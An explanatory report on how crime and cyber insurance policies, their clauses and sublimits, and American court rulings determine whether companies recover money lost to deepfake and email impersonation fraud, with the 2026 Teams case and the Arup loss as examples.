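# How insurers price and exclude losses from AI-enabled fraud

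## Fraud insurance and AI impersonation: the basics

Companies buy fraud insurance to get back money that criminals trick them out of. Usually the criminal poses as a supplier, a lawyer or the boss and asks for a payment. Since at least 2019, some of these criminals have used AI to copy the voice, and later the face, of the person they pose as. A deepfake is audio, video or an image that AI has made or altered to imitate a real person. AI-enabled fraud is broader and includes any fraud in which AI produces or automates part of the deception, such as a mass of tailored emails. Most of the evidence on how insurers treat these losses is American, and the rules elsewhere can differ.

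Coalition, an American company that sells cyber insurance, handled one such claim in 2026. *AI Is Changing Cybercrime* (Woods, 2026) gives Coalition's account. An employee joined a Microsoft Teams call about a confidential acquisition in Asia with a deepfake of the chief executive of their company's parent organisation. The employee then contacted a non-existent law firm that was supposed to help with the deal, signed a fake non-disclosure agreement, verified the payment instructions with the supposed lawyer, and sent $190,000 to a bank account in Hong Kong.

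Insurers use the term "social engineering fraud" for theft by deceiving a person into sending money or granting access. Some policies call it "deception fraud" or "fraudulent impersonation".

### Why the victim bears the loss first

The company had little hope of suing the thieves for the money, and its bank had only followed a payment order from an employee who was entitled to give one. In Britain this is called authorised push payment fraud, which *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer* (Heaton, 2026) explains as fraud where the victim sends the money. In the United States, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which covers business wire transfers, generally makes the customer bear the loss when its own authorised employee ordered the payment. The bank can still try to recall the money, but it has to act quickly because thieves move it through other accounts and often into cryptocurrency.

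Thieves sometimes write to the bank themselves, posing as the customer. Coalition found that 20% of the transfer frauds its policyholders reported in 2025 worked this way, with no employee involved. In these cases the company can at least argue that it never authorised the payment, unlike in the Teams call case, where an employee did.

So the company is already $190,000 down when it turns to its insurer, which owes only what the contract provides. A broker usually finds the policy for the company and often helps to bring the claim. The broker matters more here than in fire insurance, for example, because the company may hold several policies from different insurers and it isn't obvious which of them fits. Snape (2026), in *Wire fraud exposes the gaps between cyber and crime coverage*, reports a warning from a specialist at HUB, a large brokerage, that a claim can depend on who transferred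 the money, where it went and what verification procedures applied.

Insurers also try to recover stolen funds. Coalition recovered $21.8 million in 2025, an average of $202,000 per incident, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026). That average is larger than the entire Teams loss. But it is Coalition's own figure, and it doesn't measure a victim's chance of recovering anything.

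### Crime, cyber and liability policies

A crime policy repays an organisation for money or property stolen from it. A cyber policy pays for losses from security failures and data breaches, such as the cost of rebuilding systems after a ransomware attack, and sometimes includes limited cover for stolen funds. A liability policy pays what the insured organisation owes to other people.

The $190,000 was the company's own money, so losing it was a first-party loss, which liability policies don't cover. If the employee had wired away a client's money and the client had sued, the company would also have faced a third-party loss, and a liability policy could have applied.

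A company's cyber policy may not cover a fraud committed over Microsoft Teams. Kennedys' *Deepfake deception* (2026), a guide from a law firm that works for insurers, notes that cyber policies often require a failure of the insured's network security that led to unauthorised access or stolen data. An insurer can argue that a deepfake call involved no "security failure" because the thieves exploited an employee's trust and did not break into the company's systems. If that argument succeeds, the loss falls under crime or media cover, which is narrower, or is not insured.

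Coverage can therefore depend more on what the caller asks for than on how the caller asks. *Voice Phishing Is Now The Second Most Common Way In* (Hinton, 2026) describes the usual split for telephone fraud. If the caller persuades a help desk to reset a password and ransomware follows, the company normally has a cyber claim. If the caller instead persuades the finance team to redirect a payment, the loss may fall under the social engineering section of a crime policy.

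That split is only a rule of thumb, and the Teams claim doesn't fit it neatly because a cyber insurer handled it. Coalition has covered transfers induced by deepfakes since 2024, its head of cyber underwriting told CyberScoop for *Organizations can now buy cyber insurance that covers deepfakes*. A policy's name is a weak guide to what it covers. In *Deepfakes Put Insurers in Deep Water*, written for fellow actuaries, Thiel lists five kinds of policy that a deepfake incident might involve, most of them liability policies, and finds no set rule for which kind such incidents fall under.

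### The clauses that decide the payment

An insurance policy is mostly a stack of clauses, and the Teams claim would have to pass through several kinds of them.

To be covered, a loss must first fall under an insuring agreement, a clause that states one kind of loss the insurer promises to pay. A crime policy may have separate insuring agreements for theft by employees, forged cheques and social engineering fraud. If an impostor tricks an employee into willingly sending a payment, the company needs an agreement that covers that kind of loss.

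An exclusion is a clause that removes a kind of loss from cover. Suppose a company's policy has an insuring agreement for theft by computer, which the company thinks includes a fake video call, and an exclusion for transfers made by an employee with authority to make them. If such an employee sent money because of a fake call, the exclusion would remove the loss from cover even if the company was right about the insuring agreement.

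An endorsement is an added clause that widens, narrows or clarifies the policy. Many companies get their social engineering cover through one, and Thiel notes that Chubb, a large insurer, has put its deepfake cover into its social engineering endorsement. An endorsement with "deepfake" in its title does not necessarily cover stolen money. Coalition (2025) announced a Deepfake Response endorsement for companies whose reputation a deepfake has damaged, and it pays for services such as forensic analysis and legal help with getting the fake taken down. Recovering the $190,000 would depend on Coalition's separate cover for fraudulent transfers.

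A verification condition makes cover depend on checking a payment request, usually by calling back a number already on file. The employee in the Teams case checked with the supposed lawyer, who was one of the thieves or working with them. Whether that check satisfies the condition depends on the wording. If the policy requires a call to a number already on file, the company would have a weak argument for cover.

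Even a claim that clears all of this may bring in much less than the loss. The retention is the part of a loss that the insured bears before the insurer pays anything. A sublimit is a cap on one kind of loss, lower than the policy's overall limit, and Hinton notes that social engineering cover often has one. In a policy that subtracts the retention before applying the cap, a loss larger than the retention works out as

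payment = the smaller of (loss − retention) and the sublimit.

Suppose a policy has an overall limit of $1 million, a retention of $25,000 and a $100,000 sublimit for social engineering fraud (these terms are invented, not Coalition's). A $190,000 loss less the retention is $165,000, which exceeds the sublimit, so the insurer pays $100,000 and the company bears $90,000. If the same loss fell under an insuring agreement with the full $1 million limit, the insurer would pay $165,000 and the company would bear $25,000. This is why companies and insurers go to court over which clause covers a fraud even when both accept that one does.

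### What AI changes in an old fraud

The scheme used in the Teams call was at least seven years old. Trend Micro's *Unusual CEO Fraud via Deepfake Audio Steals US$243,000 From UK Company* describes a March 2019 case, first reported by the Wall Street Journal, in which a caller used a synthetic voice to impersonate the chief executive of a British energy company's German parent. The caller asked the head of the British company for an urgent transfer to a supplier in Hungary, promised to reimburse it, and got the money. Apart from the synthetic voice, this was the "boss needs a favour" fraud that criminals had long run by email.

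AI has mainly made the deception faster to prepare. Shelley Ma, who leads incident response at Coalition, told CyberScoop in December 2025 that attackers could produce dozens of tailored voice or text impersonations in minutes, work that used to take days of research. Employees have also lost some warning signs. Kennedys mentions bad grammar and spelling, which used to give away many fraudulent emails, and a familiar face on a video call removes another reason for doubt.

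AI also increases the scale of fraud, more through email than through video. In a business email compromise (BEC), criminals hijack or imitate a business email account, usually to redirect a payment. Woods describes how criminals used to do much of this work manually, writing the bait, stealing the password, and then reading through the mailbox for something to exploit. AI can increasingly do each of these steps, so criminals can target companies that were once not worth the trouble.

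Deepfake calls remain uncommon. In the same interview, Ma said that 98% of Coalition's claims involved no advanced use of AI, because cheaper methods, such as faking the number a call comes from, still worked well.

A recent American prosecution better illustrates what AI doesn't change about this kind of fraud. In November 2026 federal prosecutors in New York announced charges against three people over about $129 million taken from companies around the world. (The US Department of Justice's announcement, *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026), uses the US government's current term for AI.) According to ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026), the indictment alleges that the scheme targeted thousands of companies over more than a year and a half. An accounts employee would get an email from the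 "chief executive" about a confidential transaction, then a phone or video call in which AI mimicked the executive's voice and sometimes face. The employee would then be referred to a "lawyer" at a major firm, who gave the instructions for the wire. A British technology company lost about $11.5 million and a Missouri hospital system nearly $5 million, according to Heaton's summary of the reports. These are allegations; no court has convicted any of the three on these charges, and lawyers for one of them deny the charges.

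At the end of this script, as in the Teams claim, an employee with the power to send money decides to send it. Heaton argues that the lawyer is more important to the scheme than the deepfake. A second voice makes the request look as though professionals have already checked it, and the lawyer gives the employee a reason not to check further, because the deal is secret and the colleague who would normally approve the payment mustn't know. Heaton's firm sells advice on such fraud, so the emphasis on procedure is unsurprising, but the reasoning seems right. Calling back a number the company already holds, or requiring a second person to approve the payment, works equally well however good the imitation is. This is also why insurers care so much about who authorised a transfer, a question that long predates deepfakes.

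### The Arup loss

Arup, the London-based engineering firm, suffered the best-known large loss of this kind. Early in 2024, an employee in its Hong Kong office joined a video call with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and other colleagues (Fortune, 2024). The employee had made 15 transfers totalling about HK$200 million (US$26 million) by the time Hong Kong police received a report on 29 January (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024). Arup (2024) later put the fraud and its associated costs at £25.4 million.

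Arup's published statements about the fraud do not make clear whether an insurer paid any of the loss. The chair's foreword to Arup's *Financial Statement 2024* (2025) attributes the fraud to "fake voice, signatures and images" and says the attack did not affect the firm's networks or financial stability, but it does not mention insurance. Building's *Accounts show firm has shelled out more than £43m on cost-cutting* reports that the following year's accounts treated the incident as resolved and booked no exceptional item for it. "Resolved" could mean that an insurer paid, that banks recovered the money, or that Arup had absorbed the loss. Arup's *Financial Statements and Reports* for that year mention professional indemnity insurance, but that is a liability policy for claims that others bring against the firm.

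Arup would have had the same trouble claiming on a cyber policy as the company on the Teams call. Its chief information officer, Rob Greig, says in the World Economic Forum's *This engineering firm was hit by a deepfake fraud* that the thieves compromised no systems, and he prefers to call the fraud "technology-enhanced social engineering". The size of the loss would also have been a problem, because the hypothetical policy above would pay $100,000 for a $26 million fraud, the same as for the $190,000 one.

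Companies seldom publish their claims, so most public information about this insurance comes from policy wordings, court rulings, regulatory filings and the statistics insurers choose to release. These sources bear on three questions. The first is whether the company, its bank or one of its insurers pays when an impostor talks an employee into a transfer. The second is how conditions, caps and new AI exclusions affect what the insurer pays. The third is whether the insurance makes companies harder to defraud, because insurers insist on callbacks and second approvals, or a little more careless, because they expect to be reimbursed.

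## What crime and cyber policies say about impersonation losses

An American crime policy covers a company only under the insuring agreements for which its opening pages show a limit. After losing money to a fake call, the company has to find an agreement whose wording matches what happened. The possible agreements are forgery, computer fraud, funds transfer fraud and social engineering fraud.

Two complete policy wordings show how these agreements fit together. One is the *Commercial Crime Policy* (2021) from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), whose model forms many American insurers adopt. The other is the crime policy that Travelers (2022), a large American insurer, issued to the alumni classes of Dartmouth College for 2022 to 2025. The $190,000 Teams claim went to a cyber insurer, so applying these crime forms to it is hypothetical. Courts have also interpreted similar wording differently.

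### Forgery

Forgery cover pays when someone fakes a signature on a payment instrument. ISO's form applies it to "checks, drafts, promissory notes, or similar written promises" to pay a fixed sum. The policyholder must prove that a thief signed another person's name on one of these documents or altered it, and that this directly caused the loss.

The thieves in the Teams case produced a fake non-disclosure agreement, but that document was not an instruction to pay. The bank acted on an instruction from a real employee. The Travelers policy requires a handwritten signature physically on the instrument, while ISO accepts electronic signatures, but only on the same kinds of instrument.

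### Computer fraud

The standard Travelers form, which dates from 2009, defines computer fraud as "the use of any computer to fraudulently cause a transfer" of money out of the company's premises or its bank. Under that wording, the defrauded company has a decent argument for coverage, because the thieves used computers to make the fake chief executive and run the call that caused the transfer. According to National Law Review's *Social Engineering Fraud and Your Crime Policy* (2026), insurers usually reply that the computer only carried a message and a human being decided to pay. Many courts have accepted this argument.

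Insurers have since rewritten the computer fraud clause. An endorsement in the Dartmouth policy replaces the old definition with one that requires a fraudulent entry or change of data "directly into a Computer System". Under the new definition, an entry made by an employee who relied on a fraudulent instruction doesn't count, except in a narrow case involving software contractors. ISO's 2021 form covers a fraudulent entry of electronic data that moves the company's money "without your knowledge or consent".

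Both phrases fit the Teams claim badly. The employee, not the thieves, presumably logged in to the bank's system, entered the Hong Kong account and the amount, and approved the payment. The reason for the payment was false, but the employee was entitled to make the entry, and it recorded exactly the payment they intended.

The company could still argue that the fake video was data the thieves fraudulently entered into its computers, since ISO's definition of electronic data includes images and sounds sent to software. It would also have to show that the money moved without its knowledge or consent. It could argue that consent obtained by a trick isn't consent, but lack of knowledge would be harder to show, because the employee responsible for making payments knew about the transfer.

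ISO's form excludes loss that results from an employee "acting upon any kind of instruction" to pay money when the instruction proves to be fraudulent, which closely matches the facts of the Teams claim.

### Funds transfer fraud

This coverage applies only when the bank is the one deceived. Under ISO's form, the company must prove that its bank debited its account because of an instruction that seemed to come from the company but was sent by an impostor without the company's knowledge or consent. ISO's *Commercial Crime Policy* (2005) likewise covered a "fraudulent instruction" directing a financial institution to transfer funds.

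The clause fits frauds in which thieves contact the bank themselves. It would also fit a thief who phoned the bank using a clone of the company treasurer's voice, because the form includes instructions given by telephone. It doesn't fit the Teams claim, in which the bank received a genuine instruction from an employee.

The 2009 Travelers form had a further definition of funds transfer fraud, which covered an instruction that the company received and that purported to come from an employee but was sent by someone else. This closely resembles the fake-boss fraud. The endorsement that adds social engineering cover deletes this definition and states that funds transfer fraud does not include social engineering fraud. It therefore moves the fake-boss loss to a separate agreement with its own limit, which in the Dartmouth policy is $100,000 with a $5,000 retention.

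### Social engineering and fraudulent impersonation

Insurers created this agreement to cover losses that the others leave out. When Chubb launched its version in August 2014, its crime insurance manager, Greg Bangs, told Insurance Journal (2014) that crime policies pay when a third party takes money, whereas these scams trick employees into sending it. ISO published an optional endorsement the following year. According to Verisk's *Clever criminals and the evolving ISO Crime and Fidelity program*, ISO's 2022 revision moved the agreement into the main forms and extended it to cases where thieves persuade an employee to change a supplier's bank details, so that later payments on genuine invoices go to the thieves.

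To claim under ISO's 2021 wording, the company must prove that it relied in good faith on a payment instruction that appeared to come from someone on a short list, that an impostor issued the instruction, and that the money went somewhere beyond the company's control. The wording again uses the phrase "knowledge or consent", but here it refers to the person being impersonated, so the employee's willingness to pay no longer prevents a claim.

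The first problem is the list of people whose impersonation a policy covers. ISO lists clients, vendors and "authorized persons", meaning employees, directors and others with authority to order payments. Chubb describes the impostor as posing as "a vendor, client or authorized employee", and Intact Insurance's *Social Engineering Fraud Coverage* (2020), a Canadian wording, lists three similar groups.

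The fake caller in the Teams claim posed as the parent company's chief executive, who isn't clearly any of these. In both the ISO and Travelers forms, an employee is, broadly, someone the insured pays and directs. If the parent bought the policy for the whole group, the chief executive counts, because both forms treat an employee of one insured company as an employee of all of them. If the subsidiary bought its own policy, the chief executive probably counts only if they also sit on the subsidiary's board and have the power to order payments.

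The fake lawyer is harder to fit into the policy definitions. A vendor must have an existing relationship with the company, which an invented law firm cannot have. Travelers also covers impersonation of vendors' and clients' attorneys, and its definition of employee includes a lawyer the company has retained, so posing as the company's real outside lawyer would qualify, but posing as an invented one would not. The insurer could therefore argue that the instruction to pay came from the lawyer and that the chief executive only made the introduction. The company would answer that the chief executive ordered the deal and the lawyer supplied the details. The company's reading seems to me closer to how the fraud worked, but the amount at stake would justify an insurer in disputing it.

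Neither form covers losses to certain impostors. Both exclude financial institutions from the definition of vendor, so they don't cover a loss to a thief who uses a cloned voice to pose as the company's banker and urgently asks it to move money to a "safe" account. They also don't cover losses to a thief posing as a tax official or a prospective supplier.

### Email, telephone and video

Giving the instruction on a Teams call wouldn't rule out coverage. ISO's 2021 form covers written instructions and those sent by email, text message, instant message, fax, telephone "or other electronic means". Travelers covers electronic instructions and "telephonic voice". ISO's original endorsement, which PropertyCasualty360's *Fraudulent Impersonation* (2015) reprints, didn't specify a medium.

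Lawyers who act for policyholders still warn about narrower wordings. *Deepfakes and Insurance Policy Hot Takes* (Bennett and King, 2025) points out that a definition of "fraudulent instruction" built around email or written communication could leave out a video deepfake, and National Law Review mentions endorsements that might exclude voice deepfakes or manipulated video. Neither quotes a policy with such wording. The warning still deserves attention because insurers write their own variants, and Kennedys, which represents insurers, notes that definitions of phishing may require an email compromise. A buyer can check for this gap by reading how the policy defines the fraud it covers.

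### Whose money, and what it was for

ISO's form covers property that the policyholder owns, holds for others, or was legally liable for before the loss. A law firm that wires a client's deposit to a thief can therefore claim for it, but the client can't, because the policy benefits only the policyholder.

ISO's agreement does not cover the loss when the thief deceives the company's customer instead of the company, because it only covers transfers the company makes. *What to Know About Cyber-Enabled Fraud and How Insurance Can Help* (DeField, Weeks and Moore, 2026) describes thieves who use an employee's stolen email login to ask customers for payment. The customer pays the thief and the company's invoice stays unpaid, but the company has transferred nothing.

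Coverage also depends on what the thief asks for. ISO's form excludes any loss involving cryptocurrency, and its impersonation agreement covers only money and securities, so a company needs a further endorsement to cover laptops that an employee ships to a fake client.

The Travelers endorsement has an exclusion that is a bigger problem for the Teams claim. It bars coverage for loss due to any investment in securities or ownership in a corporation, "whether or not such investment is genuine". The fake chief executive was talking about a confidential acquisition, so an insurer could argue that the company lost the $190,000 on a bogus investment. The company would reply that it lost the money to an impostor and never invested in anything, and American courts generally read an unclear exclusion against the insurer. The exclusion is still important because a secret acquisition is the standard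 cover story for this fraud.

### Verification conditions

A verification condition can appear in several places in a policy, and where it appears affects who has to prove what. ISO's 2015 endorsement let the buyer choose whether to verify every instruction, only those above a set amount, or none. If the buyer chose verification, it became "a precondition to coverage", to be met by "a pre-arranged callback or other established verification procedure".

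The 2021 form offers no such choice. The company "must make a reasonable effort to verify, but not through email", and must record the result before any money moves. It has to check with the client or vendor who supposedly sent the instruction, or with an authorised person other than the supposed sender. Read literally, this rule means that an employee who gets a request from the chief executive can't verify it just by phoning the real chief executive, and has to ask somebody else. That makes sense if thieves may control the chief executive's phone or email, though it would surprise most finance staff.

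The supposed lawyer in the Teams case was not a client, vendor or authorised person, so the employee's check would fail this condition. The Arup employee, who saw several deepfaked colleagues on one call, would have had a similar problem. Asking a second person on the call would have been an attempt to verify the request, but that person was also a deepfake.

ISO's wording doesn't specify which number to call. If an employee calls the number in a fraudulent email, the insurer will say that the effort wasn't reasonable. Tokio Marine HCC's *Computer Crime Policy* avoids that argument for payment orders from customers. For transfers above a set amount, it requires "a call back to a predetermined telephone number" from the written agreement with the customer, or another method that the insurer has approved in writing, along with a record made at the time. DeField and colleagues mention policies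 that accept a separate confirming email, which ISO's wording rules out. A company that changes insurers may therefore find that its procedure no longer meets the policy's requirements.

Intact Insurance's *Social Engineering Endorsement* (2020) puts its callback requirement in the insuring agreement. Normally the policyholder has to prove that a loss falls within the insuring agreement, while the insurer has to prove that an exclusion applies. The policyholder must therefore prove that it made the callback, and a missing phone log could defeat the claim. ISO lists its verification duty among the conditions, which is less mild than it sounds because another condition bars the policyholder from suing unless it has complied with all the policy's terms.

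The Travelers social engineering endorsement has no verification condition, but callbacks can still affect cover. The application forms part of the policy, and an intentional misrepresentation of a material fact removes cover. If a company states on the application that it calls back every new payee, knowing that it doesn't, the insurer has a reason to refuse a claim.

### What one loss pays

Even a perfect claim runs into the sublimit. National Law Review puts the common range for social engineering endorsements at $25,000 to $250,000.

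On a $600,000 loss under a $250,000 sublimit, the insurer pays at most $250,000, so the company bears at least $350,000. A $25,000 retention does not change these amounts if the policy subtracts it from the loss before applying the sublimit, as ISO's form does, because the remaining $575,000 still exceeds the sublimit. If the policy subtracts the retention from the sublimit instead, the company's share rises to $375,000. ISO's form also excludes the cost of proving the claim, which adds to the company's share.

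ISO's form treats a series of related acts as one occurrence with one limit, so splitting a payment into several transfers doesn't raise the limit. Arup's 15 transfers would have counted as a single loss.

Under ISO's form, money the bank recovers goes first to the company, for covered loss above what the insurer paid. Ignoring the retention, if the bank recovers $200,000 of a $600,000 loss, the company's share falls from $350,000 to $150,000 and the insurer still pays its full $250,000.

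A high retention can make the cover nearly worthless. DeField and colleagues give the example of a cyber policy with a $100,000 sublimit for fraudulent transfers and a $1 million retention. The company must bear the first $1 million of covered loss, and the insurer then pays at most $100,000. The table compares that policy with one that has a $250,000 sublimit and an illustrative $25,000 retention. Both calculations subtract the retention before applying the sublimit.

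| Loss | Payment with $250,000 sublimit, $25,000 retention | Payment with $100,000 sublimit, $1 million retention |
|---|---|---|
| $190,000 | $165,000 | nothing |
| $600,000 | $250,000 | nothing |
| $1,050,000 | $250,000 | $50,000 |
| $3,000,000 | $250,000 | $100,000 |

If the second policy capped the loss at $100,000 before subtracting the retention, it would never pay. Such terms arise because the retention suits a large ransomware claim, and because cyber insurers expect a crime insurer to cover stolen funds. Companies that send very large payments can buy excess crime insurance that "drops down" to cover losses above a sublimit. DeField and colleagues recommend this for construction and property firms.

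### Between the crime policy and the cyber policy

Some cyber policies require a security failure, and many standard ones exclude social engineering losses outright, according to DeField and colleagues. Payne's *Law Firm Not Insured By Cyber Policy After $158K Email Scam* (Law360, April 2026) reports that two cyber insurers owed nothing to a Mississippi law firm that lost more than $158,000 to a thief using a false identity.

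Verisk says the 2022 revision of the ISO crime forms added language to make clear that some cyber risks belong in a cyber policy. That is reasonable for data breaches, but if a company's crime and cyber policies are badly matched, each insurer may say the other should cover a loss.

When both policies cover a loss but the other insurance is on different terms, the crime insurer using ISO's form pays only the part of the loss above the other policy's limit and deductible combined, "whether you can collect on it or not". Suppose the company has ISO cover with a $250,000 limit and a cyber policy with a $100,000 sublimit and a $25,000 retention. On the $190,000 Teams loss, the crime insurer pays only the $65,000 above $125,000. The cyber insurer pays $100,000 if it accepts that it pays first, and the company bears the remaining $25,000. If the cyber insurer refuses, the company may recover only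 the $65,000.

The clause works out much worse for the company with the cyber policy that has a $1 million retention. Read literally, it would mean the crime insurer owes nothing until the loss passes $1.1 million. On a $600,000 loss, neither insurer would pay, though the crime policy alone would have paid $250,000. The company has a good argument against this reading, because the clause applies only when other "valid and collectible insurance" is available, and the cyber policy pays nothing on this loss. To avoid the dispute, a broker can ask both insurers to state in writing which policy pays first.

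### Deepfakes in the wording

Neither ISO's 2021 form nor the Travelers endorsement mentions AI or deepfakes. Both can still cover a deepfake loss, because their agreements depend on whom the caller pretended to be, and cloning a voice is one way to do that. This is silent AI cover, meaning cover for AI-related loss that exists only because the policy does not mention AI. An insurer can end it by adding an exclusion.

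The Travelers definition requires the fraud to involve "a natural person impersonating" somebody on the list, and that wording could cause disputes later. A thief using a deepfake of someone's face meets the requirement. If an AI agent made the call and held the conversation on its own, an insurer might argue that no natural person had impersonated anyone, and the insured company would answer that a person had set the agent up to do it. ISO's form refers only to "an imposter".

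Other insurers do name deepfakes, though not always in the contract. Chubb's *Social Engineering Fraud Coverage for Crime Insurance*, an American product page, lists them among the threats that increase companies' exposure, but a product page doesn't commit the insurer to pay. According to *BOXX Insurance adds affirmative AI and deepfake coverage to Cyberboxx Business policy* (Recamara, 2026), BOXX added express AI and deepfake cover to its cyber policy in July 2026.

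Cover that names deepfakes has its own limits. Coalition's expanded deepfake cover, in the wording given to CyberScoop, applies to AI-made content that falsely depicts "any past or present executive or employee" or misrepresents the organisation's products or services. Like older crime forms, this wording leaves open whether a parent company's chief executive counts as an executive of the subsidiary.

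## How courts have ruled on impersonation claims

When companies and insurers go to court over which clause covers a fraud, the limit under one clause may be ten or twenty times the limit under another. Nearly all the rulings below come from American federal courts, which apply the insurance law of a particular state, so two courts can read almost the same sentence differently and both be right about their own state's law. The federal appeals courts, known as circuits, each cover a group of states. They often issue unpublished opinions, which later courts generally need not follow.

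### Whether a computer "directly" caused the loss

Before social engineering cover became common, a defrauded company usually claimed under the computer fraud clause of its crime policy, which typically paid for loss "resulting directly from" the use of a computer. Insurers and policyholders disputed the word "directly" because a deceived employee had made the payment.

Insurers read "directly" as "immediately", so a human decision between the email and the loss breaks the link. Policyholders read it as "proximate cause", meaning the email caused the loss if it set events in motion and nothing independent of the fraud interrupted them. On their reading, an employee who obeys a fake order is doing what the thief planned, so the decision to pay is part of the fraud.

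In *Apache Corporation v. Great American Insurance Company* (2016), the Fifth Circuit ruled against Apache, a Houston oil producer that sought insurance coverage for a payment fraud. In March 2013, a caller claiming to represent Petrofac, a supplier, asked an Apache employee in Scotland to send Petrofac's payments to a new bank account. The employee asked for a formal request on Petrofac's letterhead. A week later, Apache received an email from petrofacltd.com (the real domain was petrofac.com) with a signed letter attached. One employee called the number on the letterhead and concluded that the request was genuine, and another approved the change. Apache then sent the thieves about $7 million that it owed Petrofac on genuine invoices. It recovered much of the money and put its remaining loss at about $2.4 million, before a $1 million deductible.

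The trial judge ruled for Apache because the email had been a "substantial factor" in the loss, despite the later callback and approval. The Fifth Circuit reversed, calling the email "merely incidental to the occurrence of the authorized transfer of money" and citing the phone call before the email, the callback to the wrong number and the genuine invoices.

The court also worried that, because almost all frauds involve a computer at some point, a clause covering every fraud that used an email would amount to general fraud insurance. The insurer may well have meant to sell something narrower, but it chose the words "any computer", and the clause did not mention hacking. The court gave weight to a Texas policy of reading identical insurance clauses the same way across states, and it found that other courts had mostly refused cover. The one decision it discussed that had treated emails alone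 as computer fraud came from a Connecticut court, which had since vacated it.

*Apache* is a weaker precedent than its frequent citation suggests, because the opinion is unpublished and the record contained no depositions. Robins Kaplan's *Phishing Scam Is Not Covered Computer Fraud Under Commercial Crime Policy* reports that the court later denied Apache's request to reconsider and the insurer's request to publish the opinion.

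### Medidata and American Tooling

In 2018 two other appeals courts ruled for the policyholder. The first case, *Medidata*, involved a fraud much like the Teams claim but without AI. The facts come from the 2017 decision by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, *Medidata Solutions, Inc. v. Federal Insurance Co.*

In September 2014 an accounts employee at Medidata, which provides online services for clinical trials, received an email that appeared to come from the company's president, with the president's name, email address and photograph. It described a confidential acquisition and told the employee to do whatever a lawyer called Michael Meyer asked. Someone claiming to be Meyer phoned the same day and demanded a wire transfer. The employee replied that this would need an email from the president and the approval of two senior colleagues. All three then received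 another fake email in the president's name telling them to process and approve the payment, and they sent $4,770,226. Two days later the supposed lawyer asked for more, and one of the approvers noticed that the "Reply To" address looked wrong.

Medidata's insurer, Federal, covered an unlawful taking or "fraudulently induced transfer" that resulted from someone fraudulently entering or changing data in the company's computer system. Federal argued that the thieves had not broken into the system, because they had emailed an inbox that accepted email from the public. It relied on *Universal American*, a 2015 decision by New York's highest court, in which healthcare providers had billed a health insurer for services they never gave. The court found no computer fraud because authorised users had submitted the false content through the normal route.

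The trial judge and the Second Circuit both distinguished that case in *Medidata Solutions Inc. v. Federal Insurance Company*. The thieves had put code in their emails that made Gmail display the address of Medidata's president, and Gmail then added the president's name and picture. The appeals court treated the code as a fraudulent entry of data and the false sender as a change to data. It noted that New York courts generally equate "direct loss" with proximate cause. Employees had to act before the money moved, but the court held that this did not break the chain of causation because they believed they were following a senior colleague's orders. It upheld a judgment of $5,841,787, including interest, and later refused Federal's request to reconsider, according to Hunton's *Second Circuit Stands by Medidata Spoofing Decision* (2018).

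The trial judge had also found cover under the funds transfer clause, which required a transfer without the company's knowledge or consent. The judge reasoned that consent obtained by a trick did not make the transfer valid. The Second Circuit did not decide that point.

A week later the Sixth Circuit decided *American Tooling Center v. Travelers*. Thieves posing as a Chinese supplier had emailed new bank details to American Tooling, a Michigan manufacturer, which wired them about $834,000. According to Anderson Kill's *Three Appellate Courts to Address the Direct Loss Defense Against Insurance Coverage* (2018), the trial court had required the loss to follow the fraud immediately, "with no intervening steps". The Sixth Circuit reversed, reasoning that the company lost its money when it made the transfer, which the emails had induced. Covington's *Federal Courts of Appeals Clarify Scope of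 Computer Fraud Coverage* (2018) interprets the two decisions as holding that computer fraud cover extends beyond direct hacking.

*American Tooling* is harder to reconcile with *Apache* than *Medidata* is. Medidata's policy expressly mentioned induced transfers and changes to data, but American Tooling's covered "the use of any computer to fraudulently cause a transfer", which is almost identical to Apache's. Two appeals courts therefore ruled in opposite ways on nearly the same wording, one under Texas law and one under Michigan law.

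The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, has ruled both for and against policyholders. In 2016 it refused cover in *Pestmaster*, where a payroll contractor kept money that its client had authorised it to collect for taxes. SDV Law's *Second Circuit Finds Coverage in Cyber Fraud Case* (2018) notes that the court also ruled against *Taylor & Lieberman*, another of Federal's policyholders, on facts similar to Medidata's. In 2022 the court revived the claim of Ernst & Haas, a property manager whose employee had paid invoices on orders from someone posing as a superior.

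*Apache* and *Medidata* are the closest precedents for fraud with a cloned voice, because the thieves in both cases also used the telephone. Each time, an employee declined to act on a call alone and asked for something in writing, and the thieves then sent an email. The Fifth Circuit counted this against Apache, remarking that the company had arguably "invited the computer-use at issue". The Second Circuit did not discuss the call. The Medidata fraud began with an email and led to a payment the same day, while the Apache fraud began with a call and payments started about two weeks later.

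### Separate clauses for deception

Insurers were already moving deception losses into a separate clause. Mondaq's *Apache Corporation* describes *Apache* as one of the first appeals rulings on the older wording since social engineering endorsements became widespread. Once insurers rewrote the other clauses to match, a company could no longer get a higher limit just by winning the argument over the word "directly".

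In *Mississippi Silicon v. Axis*, thieves posing as a supplier emailed new bank details to Mississippi Silicon, which paid them more than $1 million. Axis paid the $100,000 limit of its social engineering clause but refused to pay under its computer and funds transfer clauses, which had limits of $1 million. The Fifth Circuit ruled for Axis in 2021 because the computer clause required a transfer without the company's knowledge or consent, and its employees had approved the payments. The trial judge in *Medidata* had ruled for the policyholder despite similar words in the funds transfer clause, but the Fifth Circuit read them literally.

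The company in *SJ Computers v. Travelers* had better facts and still lost. Carlton Fields' *Federal Court Rejects Computer Fraud Coverage for Social Engineering Loss* describes how a thief posed as a supplier and sent fake invoices to the company's purchasing manager, then hacked into the manager's email account and forwarded the invoices to the chief executive. The chief executive phoned the real supplier to check the new bank account and left a voicemail. Nobody called back before the payment deadline, so the chief executive paid.

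SJ Computers first claimed under the social engineering clause, which had a $100,000 limit, and then switched to computer fraud, which had a $1 million limit. The policy used Travelers' rewritten definition of computer fraud, which excludes entries made by a deceived employee, and it made the two kinds of cover mutually exclusive. The federal court in Minnesota dismissed the suit. The company pointed out that the thief had broken into its system, but the court reasoned that the break-in itself caused no loss and that the loss came only when the chief executive acted on the invoices. The same causation argument had been made in earlier cases, but here the policy's definition supported it. Under the wording in *American Tooling*, also a Travelers policy, the company would have had a much better case.

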